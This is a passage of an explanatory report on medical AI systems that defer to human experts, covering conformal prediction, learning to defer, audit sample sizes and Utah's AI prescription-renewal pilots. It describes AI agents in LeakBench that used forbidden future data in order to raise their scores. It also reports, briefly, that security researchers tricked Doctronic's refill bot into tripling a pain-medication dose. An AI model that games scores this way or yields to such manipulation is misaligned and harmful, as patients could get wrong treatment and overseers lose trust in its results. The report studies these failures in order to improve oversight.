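Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, a 2026 project at Harvard, instead limits the error rate among the patients on whom the system acts. With a limit of 5%, its method was wrong in 4.6% of the brain tumours it confidently labelled as having a particular mutation, compared with 9.6% for standard conformal prediction. The error rate among patients the system acts on is closer to what a clinic needs to know, but the method still requires labelled cases from the clinic that will use the software.

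### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold does not account for the expert's accuracy. Suppose software is 70% likely to be right about an image, but radiologists get such images right only 60% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, the software would send the case to a radiologist, which would probably make the result worse.

In learning to defer, developers train the system on experts' answers as well as the correct ones. David Madras and colleagues proposed an early version in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave the training a firmer mathematical basis in 2020. The ideal system sends a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

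Most tests of this method have used simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate and the radiologists 91.9%. The classic method was also 92.0% accurate, no better than the AI alone. The researchers then added a third option, which sends the radiologist the case with the AI's suggestion. The best version was 97.5% accurate and deferred 38.2% of cases.

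A version given only the type of finding in question, such as fluid around the lungs, also reached 97.5% without using the image or the AI's output. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning which types of finding to send to an expert, which a department could set as a fixed rule. The researchers also pooled the radiologists' readings into one average expert, so the result may not hold for an individual radiologist.

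Experts' performance also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's method tracks an expert's recent results and sends fewer cases when accuracy falls. It outperformed the standard method in tests with simulated experts. In a clinic, though, the system could measure the expert's accuracy only on escalated cases, and only after someone had established the right answer.

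### When a review is worth its cost

Experts' time also has a cost, and a simple rule can include it. Let *p* be the AI's chance of error on a case and *q* the expert's. An error costs *C*, and a review costs *R*. If the AI decides alone, the expected cost is *pC*. If it escalates, the expected cost is *qC* + *R*. Escalation is worthwhile when

*pC* > *qC* + *R*, or equivalently *p* > *q* + *R*/*C*.

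Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100, a review counts as a loss of 2, and the expert is wrong 3% of the time. The system should escalate when the AI's chance of error is above 5%. At 4%, the AI is more likely to be wrong than the expert, but the average loss is 4 if the AI decides alone and 5 if it escalates.

| Situation (invented figures) | Cost of error | Cost of review | Expert's error rate | Escalate above |
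|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 100 | 2 | 3% | 5% |
| More dangerous error | 1,000 | 2 | 3% | 3.2% |
| Scarce specialist | 100 | 10 | 3% | 13% |
| Tired reviewer | 100 | 2 | 8% | 10% |

Missing a disease generally does more harm than referring a healthy patient, so a system should usually require more certainty to clear a patient than to refer one to an expert. The decision should also account for the expert's error rate on that kind of case, which may be much higher than the expert's average. If the AI and the expert are both likely to be wrong, another test would probably help the patient more than another opinion.

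### What the experts receive

Escalation reduces the experts' work and also changes it. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms, 60 of them have cancer, and software sets aside 7,000 of the mammograms as normal.

| | Examinations | Cancers | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Set aside by the software | 7,000 | 3 | 0.04% |
| Read by radiologists | 3,000 | 57 | 1.9% |

Cancer is now about three times as common in the examinations radiologists read, and most of the easy normal images are gone. Each examination may take longer to read, so 70% fewer examinations could save much less than 70% of the time. Radiologists who find 85% of cancers would have found 51 of the original 60, but to find 51 of the remaining 57 they need a sensitivity of about 89%. The software's marks on the images or the higher prevalence might help them reach it, but a service should check whether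 they do.

How prevalence changes among the cases sent to experts depends on which cases the software decides itself. In the Dutch study, the software also recalled women on its own when it predicted cancer with high confidence. Cancer prevalence was therefore slightly lower among the cases sent to radiologists (8.6 per 1,000) than among those the software decided (9.8 per 1,000).

Telling a doctor that the AI has declined to answer can also affect the doctor's decision. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. The researchers used the known answers to decide which AI predictions to hide, so they chose far more accurately than a real system could.

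On the conditions where the AI was unreliable, clinicians working without it chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 50% when they saw the AI's wrong predictions and was 55% when the AI deferred to them. When it deferred, they failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without the AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had been told otherwise. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed little of this effect, but that comparison was exploratory. In the cost rule, this means that escalation itself can raise *q*.

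### Errors that the system keeps

The most dangerous failure is a confident error. Bao and colleagues found four, and in each one a single imaging report had raised the agent's confidence from below 0.5 to above 0.7. One patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the agent diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder without ordering the enzyme tests that might have cast doubt on that diagnosis.

High accuracy on the cases a system doesn't send to an expert can hide missed abnormalities. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested software on images of the digestive tract at a different resolution from the training images. Accuracy rose from 68% on all images to 85% on the quarter where the software was most confident. But sensitivity in that quarter was only 61%, so the software called about four in ten of the abnormal images there normal.

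A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found a related problem in language models. It removed the right answer from medical multiple-choice questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option, but even the better models chose it less than 40% of the time.

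The method can also fail on patients or equipment unlike those in the training data. When Olsson and colleagues used a scanner absent from the training data, the error rate exceeded the conformal limit at every level they tried. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes kidney disease models whose prediction sets should have contained the correct answer 90% of the time, but did so only 22% to 25% of the time for patients from another source. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of those patients, so a system that escalated only uncertain sets would have sent almost nobody to a doctor.

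Missing information is harder still, because a record can look complete when it isn't. When Bao and colleagues replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, the agent escalated about 96% of cases, but it got nearly 16% of the rest wrong. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three language models partial records of 50 synthetic patients, without telling them how much was missing. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. At least two of them chose different actions in 137 of 200 situations. Even with the full record, Qwen asked for more information in half the cases, while Gemini made a diagnosis in 92%. Whether such a patient saw a doctor would therefore depend heavily on which model the hospital used.

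Escalating too many cases also causes problems. Suppose a department handles 1,000 cases a day and has staff to review 200. A new scanner makes the software less certain, and escalations rise to 350. After ten working days, either 1,500 cases are waiting or reviewers have been giving each case little more than half the planned time. Longer waits add to the drawbacks of review, and rushing probably makes reviewers commit more errors. Raising the software's tolerance for error would clear the queue, but more sick patients would go home without a doctor seeing their results.

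### When the system calls for its own oversight

*AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes building escalation into the AI itself. Roy argues that existing oversight relies too much on someone outside the system deciding to look. The design has four layers. The first estimates the model's uncertainty, and the second checks whether the output fits the clinical context and can be explained. The third looks for ethical problems and for signs that the model is pursuing a poor substitute for its real goal. The fourth adapts the rules and enforces human command. Roy gives the architecture and the mathematics but has not yet tested them in a clinic.

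Clinicians who review every output miss many errors, and an alarm could direct their attention to the cases most likely to need it. The central weakness of this proposal is that the system being checked also determines when it is checked. If the model has never seen a certain disease, it may give a wrong diagnosis with high confidence and raise no alarm.

Extra layers help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the first three misses 20% of errors. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of errors get past all three, but if they all miss the same errors, 20% still get through.

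An opinion article in the health news outlet STAT, *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), compares human-on-the-loop oversight to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. A clinician could meet all four conditions that Duke Health describes and still never see the patient who needed help.

A service can reduce this risk by using some triggers that don't depend on the model, such as fixed rules set by clinicians. Patients and nurses should also be able to ask for a review. A second model might help, but Zöller and colleagues' study suggests it may make the same errors as the first. After a change of scanner or laboratory, experts can read a batch of local cases before the software acts alone again. This need not take long, since Olsson and colleagues could detect the differences they studied with 10 to 49 biopsies.

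The most important remedy is a random audit of cases that the system did not escalate. Because the sample is random, the audit can find errors that the model did not flag and the people who wrote the rules did not anticipate. The auditors should read each case before they see the software's answer, and they need to read enough cases. In the mammography example, a 10% audit of the 7,000 examinations set aside would have nearly a three in four chance of including none of the three cancers.

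## How can expert review be reduced in stages?

A health service might start by having experts review every case before the software's decision takes effect, switch to reviewing cases afterwards once the results look good, and end by auditing only a sample. Utah has been trying this since late 2025 with software that renews prescriptions. The order makes sense because patients get the most protection while people know least about the software. But the early stages in Utah cover too few cases to reveal rare errors, and they mostly measure how often the software and a doctor agree, even though both can be wrong.

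### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive some state rules for a limited time so that companies can test new products. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement, extendable once, with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The state promised not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for letting AI renew prescriptions. Renewals began in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). Federal device law still applies, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

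Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how software renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs. It then asks about the drug's purpose, effectiveness and side effects, and about the patient's allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

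A case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah if it is complex, if it contains conflicting information, or if Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The software covers about 190 medicines, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

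### The stages, and what the agreement counts

A second company, Legion Health, has a narrower agreement that covers maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's software may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must refer the patient to a clinician if the patient asks, or if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy.

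| Stage | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every case | First 250 patients, no numerical bar | First 250 requests, more than 98% agreement |
| Retrospective review of every case | Next 1,000 patients, no numerical bar | Next 1,000 requests, more than 99% agreement |
| Sampling audit | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

Doctronic must report its agreement rate, meaning the share of reviewed cases in which the doctor would have decided as the software did, but it doesn't have to reach any particular rate. Officials therefore have to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results. Legion's approach is better in this respect because everyone knows the standard in advance.

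Sources differ on what Doctronic's figure of 250 refers to. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. In the signed agreement, it means the first 250 patients in total, with no separate count for each group. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the number as 250 patients.

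The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so requiring 250 prior reviews for each class would mean at least 2,250 reviews. If 250 is instead the total, and each patient renews one drug, about 50 of the 190 drugs would never come up during prior review, even if patients took all of them in equal numbers. In practice a few drugs are far more common than the rest, so the number of drugs never reviewed would be higher.

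Doctronic was still in the first phase in early July 2026. Perrone (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were reviewing every order and that the company expected to switch to full automation soon. It is unclear whether it has since switched. Doctronic had probably passed 250 patients by July, so either the count works differently in practice or officials were not yet satisfied. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so a rule for each drug group could be added later.

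### What passing the bars would prove

Legion can have at most 4 disagreements in its first 250 requests, since 5 would put agreement at exactly 98%. With 4, the observed disagreement rate is 1.6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 4%. In the next stage, Legion can have at most 9 disagreements in 1,000 requests. With 9, the interval narrows to about 0.4% to 1.7%.

Another way to judge the bars is by how often software of a given quality would pass them. If the true disagreement rate is *d*, the chance of passing is the binomial probability of at most 4 disagreements in 250 cases, or at most 9 in 1,000.

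| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first bar | Chance of passing the second bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Less than 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

The first stage is a weak test. Software whose decisions doctors would dispute in 2% of cases would pass it almost half the time. The second stage would almost certainly stop that software, but only after patients had received the prescriptions. Doctors would later dispute about 20 of the 1,000 renewals. A state could limit this by suspending the software at the tenth disagreement, which would come after about 500 cases on average, instead of waiting for all 1,000.

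Harm is rarer than disagreement, so small stages reveal even less about it. If no patient comes to harm in all 1,250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400 by the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, a service issuing 100,000 renewals a year would harm about 240 people.

Even that limit assumes that someone records every harm. Doctronic must report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who faints because of a blood pressure drug may go to an emergency department whose staff have never heard of Doctronic. If only half of such cases reach the company, 1,250 renewals with no reported harm are compatible with a harm rate of about 1 in 200.

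### Why agreement is not safety

Most renewal requests are probably fine, so high agreement with doctors is easy to achieve. If doctors with complete information would approve 99 of every 100 requests, software that approved everything would renew every prescription that should have been stopped and still have an 89% chance of passing Legion's first bar. Doctronic has to report agreement on approvals and refusals separately, which helps. It would be most useful to know how often the software refuses or escalates requests that a doctor would refuse.

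Some disagreements are harmless. If a doctor approves a request that the software rejected as a precaution, the agreement rate falls as much as it does for a dangerous approval by the software. Doctronic also rates disagreements by medical risk. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that none had rated higher than "minor-to-moderate".

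A harder problem is that the doctor may lack the same information as the software. In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026), Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues examined the pilot and, according to Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public materials to show that the software can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. They write: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A reviewing doctor who has only the patient's answers and the dispensing record can't see those results or notes either. An invented example shows the effect on 1,000 renewals that the software approves.

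| Renewal | Doctor agrees | Doctor objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 977 | 3 | 980 |
| Inappropriate, with signs in the patient's answers | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Inappropriate, with signs only in laboratory results | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 993 | 7 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate is 99.3%, which would meet Legion's second threshold. But 20 renewals were inappropriate, and 16 of them count as agreements. The doctor was wrong in three of the seven disagreements.

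The reviewers also work for Doctronic, which needs good results to reach the next phase. This could affect how they judge borderline cases, even if no one is dishonest. A doctor who reviews a decision the software has already made may also go along with it, as doctors did in many of the experiments on automation bias.

A state could address these problems by paying outside clinicians to judge a sample of requests using the full medical record, without seeing the software's answer. It could also slip in some requests known to be unsafe, to measure how many the reviewers catch.

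Reviews of ordinary requests don't test deliberate misuse either. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers tricked the system behind the refill bot into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The state says the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances.

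### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. In their view, every refill needs a clinical reassessment, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect, and may otherwise stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

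The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was approving every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care. They also said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the state could change or cancel the pilot, and that the board was welcome to examine the data. The department told KUER that the board's concerns seemed "rooted in misperceptions" and that the law had not required the state to consult the board (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026).

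The state was right about which phase the pilot was in, but this only partly answers the board's objection. The objection is strongest for the later phases, when no doctor approves a renewal in advance. Even in the first phase, a doctor who reads a chatbot's summary does less than the reassessment the board described.

### What the software can't see

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed missing information by comparing a full health record with the dispensing record that Doctronic uses. A health record may show declining kidney function, low blood pressure, a new pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug, while a dispensing record mainly shows what the patient collected. Drug Topics (2026) notes that the software can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but a pharmacist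 can.

The office considered three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain the health record or arrange a free telehealth visit before any renewal, require it to offer these and record why patients declined, or change nothing. The office recommended the second option, arguing that a strict requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

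It also argued that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes levothyroxine for thyroid disease and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic points out that both drugs need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum itself mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug also on the list.

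The office did propose tighter rules for some drugs. Doctronic would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs. Before each refill, patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, neurological decline and planned procedures, and any worrying answer would go to a doctor. These patients would also need a doctor's visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

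These changes followed public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. Several doctors and pharmacists had checked the list before launch and removed some drugs, but they left flecainide on it. Reviewing 250 patients might never have exposed the problem, because few or none of them may have been taking flecainide. Experts may therefore prevent more harm by spending a few hours checking the drug list than by spending the same time approving individual refills.

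### The case for going ahead

The state and the company argue that the present system also harms patients. People who run out of refills may wait weeks for an appointment and stop taking their medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but he included people who can't afford the drug.

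Their best argument is probably that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Most states, including Utah, let pharmacists supply some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. If Doctronic asks every patient about side effects and interactions, it may well be more thorough than some of these clinicians and pharmacists.

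The office concedes that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past test results also matter most in long-term disease, which is what Doctronic treats. Nobody has published a comparison of error rates between Doctronic's renewals and ordinary ones in Utah. The agreement rate is no substitute, because it compares the software with Doctronic's doctors, not with the care patients would otherwise get.

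The pilot's benefits are also still unclear. About three months in, the office had only anecdotal evidence and had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. Officials may therefore have to decide whether to relax review before they know what patients gain from the pilot.

### The first nine months

On 22 October 2026 KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. The summary has no breakdown of the rest, which could include escalations, ineligible drugs and patients who gave up. If many of those requests went to doctors, the software is saving much less expert time than its 190-drug list suggests.

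Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state had earlier cited a rate of more than 99%, according to Axios. That figure may come from a company study described in the agreement, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits, which were not prescription renewals. A 97% rate would fall short of Legion's first threshold, although the two companies may count disagreements differently.

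Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state. Among the renewals reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. It is hard to judge how worrying this is without knowing how many renewals were reviewed. If 600 were reviewed, the rate is about 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.7%. If all 2,317 requests were reviewed, the rate is about 0.6%. A renewal can raise a safety concern without harming anyone, so the 13 cases don't contradict the company's claim of no adverse events. But they are a better guide to risk than the absence of reported harm, because reviewers looked for them.

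### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah expanded the programme in October 2026. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the plans include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that outside evaluators will take part this time. Their involvement improves on Doctronic's original pilot, which *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* (Stanford FSI) had criticised for having no plans for an independent evaluation.

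KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that the acne pilot lets an AI system issue a patient's first prescription but requires doctors to review every case. This requirement seems right, because the software may have to diagnose the patient, and nobody knows how that patient will react to the drug. With a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and the patient has already taken the drug. Good results from renewals would therefore be a poor reason to shorten prior review for new prescriptions.

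### How many cases to audit

In Doctronic's third phase, doctors would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Whether that is enough depends on the number of cases reviewed, not the percentage. If an error occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance that an audit of *n* random cases includes at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, they need to audit twice as many cases.

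| How often the error occurs | Cases to audit if reviewers catch every error | Cases to audit if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 150 | About 300 |
| 0.5% | About 600 | About 1,200 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 6,000 |

The AI completed fewer than 67 requests a month in the first nine months. At that volume, a 10% audit would cover at most about seven requests a month and take more than seven years to reach 600. If Doctronic issued 10,000 renewals a month, even a 5% audit would reach 600 in about five weeks. A small service should therefore audit a fixed number of cases, or keep reviewing all of them until it has reviewed enough.

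The total also needs to be split by type of drug, because an audit of 600 renewals might include only a handful for blood thinners, where a mistake can cause a serious bleed. Auditors could check every blood thinner renewal and a much smaller share of those for allergy tablets, as long as they choose the allergy tablet renewals at random and weight the results when estimating the overall error rate.

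These figures apply only to the software version that produced the cases. Doctronic plans to update its clinical guidelines regularly and use patient outcomes to train the AI, but the three-phase schedule does not restart the count after a change. The software in use at the sampling stage could therefore differ from the version that doctors checked in the first 250 patients.

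## What goes wrong when experts leave model building and updating?

A wrong prescription renewal affects one patient, but a mistake in a model can affect everyone it assesses until somebody notices. Experts can prevent such mistakes when they label the training data, decide what the model should predict and from which information, rate its output, and approve new versions. Software can now do much of this work, often well, but it tends to miss problems that don't lower the score it is set up to improve.

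### How a model learned that asthma protects people

In the mid-1990s Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on models that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death to help hospitals decide which patients to admit. According to *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), his neural network reached an AUC of 0.86. The AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

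Another program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain the rule when the computer scientists asked. Hospitals gave these patients more care, often sending them straight to intensive care, and this lowered their risk of death.

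An accuracy test would not have caught this. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die under ordinary hospital care. Of those with asthma, 15% would die under the same care, but intensive care reduces this to 5%. The model correctly learns from the records that 5% of patients with asthma die, compared with 10% of the others. If the developers test it on other patients from the same hospitals, its predictions will still be accurate, because those with asthma also received intensive care. The predictions go wrong only when a hospital uses them to decide who needs care. Patients with asthma then look safe to send home and lose the intensive care that lowered their risk of death.

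More data would not have helped either, because someone had to see the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death and know how hospitals treat asthma. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model that shows each factor's effect separately. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reports that this model, fitted to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, found the same link.

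A developer can delete the asthma effect from such a model, as *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) criticises this kind of repair. The data describe people who received hospital care, but the doctor wants to know what would happen to someone sent home. Deleting one odd effect doesn't fix this mismatch, and it may leave other misleading effects that look too plausible for a doctor to question.

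### Fewer expert labels

Labeling takes a lot of time. In *On the construction of a large-scale database*, doctors spent 82.5 hours marking 1,500 lung scans. The team dropped five of its eight trainee specialists because of unsatisfactory labels or scheduling conflicts.

Active learning tries to get more out of each label. The developer trains a first model on a small labelled set, runs it on the unlabelled images and asks experts to label the ones with the least certain predictions. The developer then retrains the model and repeats the process. *When uncertainty guides learning* reports 99.7% accuracy on kidney CT images with labels for only 2,000 of 8,716, which is 77% fewer than labelling every image. The gain over picking images at random can be much smaller. In *SmartHisto*, a model that outlines tissue reached its target with 53 labelled image tiles chosen by active learning, compared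 with 60 chosen at random.

Software can also draft the labels for experts to correct. In *An artificial intelligence platform for automated measurement and count estimation*, marking ovarian follicles by hand took 220 seconds, and correcting the software's drafts was about 2.2 times as fast. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, found no significant time saving when two ophthalmologists in Seoul used such drafts to mark signs of diabetic eye disease on 36 images. The doctors confirmed more lesions with the drafts, mostly the tiny bulges in blood vessels that people tend to miss. Some of these extra lesions could be software mistakes that a doctor accepted, and the researchers say this risk needs its own study.

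With active learning, as with escalation, experts may also never see the images that the model gets wrong with high confidence. New models are especially bad at estimating their own uncertainty, and Kim and colleagues found that random selection worked best in the first round. Their best method for later rounds still chose 30% of the images at random.

Weak supervision goes further by replacing most expert labels with rough ones, which software may extract from old medical reports. This can work well. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels* found that software for classifying tissue images could tolerate about 10% wrong labels when there were two possible answers and about 20% when there were more. In *GreenRFM* (2026), a model trained on labels from a language model did slightly better than one trained on curated labels, with an AUC of 0.874 against 0.858.

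Outlining organs seems harder. *Taurus* (2026) found that models trained on AI-made outlines in CT scans performed much worse than models trained on human ones. In one dataset, 13 of the 78 training labels had failed because of the scan's orientation, and the automated review step had no tool to fix that. Anyone who opened those scans would probably have seen the problem.

### When the test labels are wrong too

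Developers can compensate for some bad training labels, but bad labels in the test data make it hard to tell how good the model is. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) shows that this matters most for rare findings.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show a rare disease. A language model labels all 100 correctly but also labels 2% of the healthy scans as diseased, which adds 198 false labels. A diagnostic model with a true sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% will flag 90 of the real cases and about 10 of the 198 false ones. Its sensitivity measured against these labels is therefore about 100 out of 298, or 34%.

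That would make a good model look terrible, and somebody would probably investigate. It is more dangerous if the diagnostic model makes the same mistakes as the labelling model, because it then flags all 198 false cases as well and its measured sensitivity rises to 97%. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that related models can reproduce each other's errors with high confidence.

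*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 27% of the test answers in MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of whether AI can calculate medical risk scores, were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. The benchmark's developers had used GPT-4 to extract the patient's details from each case. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin.

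The team had five copies of a newer model recalculate each answer, and sent 50 of the cases with the largest disagreements to doctors. The new answers matched the doctors' answers in 74% of those cases, while the old answers matched in 20%. The team then trained two copies of a small language model, one on the old answers and one on the new. On the 50 cases sent to doctors, the copy trained on the new answers scored 51.9% and the other scored 38.4%.

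Doctors checked only about 5% of the test set, but they did so without seeing either answer and focused on the cases where the two answers disagreed most. This is probably a good model for saving expert time. Its one clear weakness, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge, is that if all five copies misread a scoring rule in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer.

### Are experts' labels any better?

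Supporters of automation can fairly reply that experts' labels are inconsistent too, and that software doesn't tire during long labeling tasks. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee agreed on the accuracy of 83.8% of AI answers to patients' questions, while a language model agreed with the senior doctor on 89.5%.

A large set of slightly unreliable labels can be more useful than a small set of careful ones, particularly when the errors are random. If three labellers each make mistakes in 15% of cases, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong in only about 6%. But a majority vote does not correct mistakes that all the labellers share.

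Experts' inconsistency is a good reason to ask them for fewer routine labels, but not to exclude them from labeling the test set, where several can read each case independently. It is also irrelevant to the asthma problem, because the label there was whether the patient had died, which nobody disputed.

### Letting AI agents design the model

Automated machine learning tries many combinations of inputs and settings and keeps those that score best. AI agents now do the same job by writing their own code. This saves specialists many small decisions, but some of these concern what the model must not use.

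*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respect the most basic of these limits. A model that predicts a patient's risk of death at admission can't use the length of the hospital stay, because nobody knows it yet. But old records include it, and using it improves the model's score on those records. In September 2026, agents based on DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6-astra each used this kind of information in all ten runs when told only to maximise the score. When the researchers added that the prediction had to work at admission, neither agent used it in any of ten runs. In a much smaller test, a Claude model avoided the mistake with or without that instruction.

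A simple selection program with no language model made the same mistake, so the main cause is the goal people set. The usual score, AUROC, doesn't reveal the mistake well. On real records from 430,731 admissions, the forbidden information raised AUROC by only 0.07, which could be mistaken for ordinary progress. It raised by 0.38 another measure that depends more on how many of the flagged patients die.

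A one-sentence rule from an expert fixed the problem for the two newer agents, and an automatic check of when each piece of information became available also caught it. Neither takes much expert time, but someone has to know that the rule is needed and when each item enters the record. The asthma model would have passed the timing check, because a patient's history of asthma is known at admission.

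A hospital can catch some of these mistakes by running a new model silently, so that it makes predictions for current patients but nobody acts on the predictions. In *DEPLOYR*, 12 models tested this way generally had AUROCs several percentage points lower than in tests on old records. One possible reason was that the live system did not have some of the information in the old records in time.

### Language models as judges

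Developers also need ratings of what a finished system writes, such as a discharge summary, and they increasingly get them from a second language model. In a study described in *Artificial Authority*, the model acting as judge took 22 seconds per summary and doctors took about 10 minutes, so using the model to rate 1,000 summaries would save about 160 hours of doctors' time. Its scores were also close to the doctors'. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with doctors on answers to patients' questions about surgery, using four clearly defined categories.

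The results are worse for less structured tasks. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open models on German hospital documents that experts had already rated. They then worked out what would change if one of the better judges replaced the experts:

- The rating changed in 57.2% of cases.
- The preferred text changed in 41.7% of comparisons between two discharge summaries.
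- The judge missed 10% of the major or critical errors in letters to patients.

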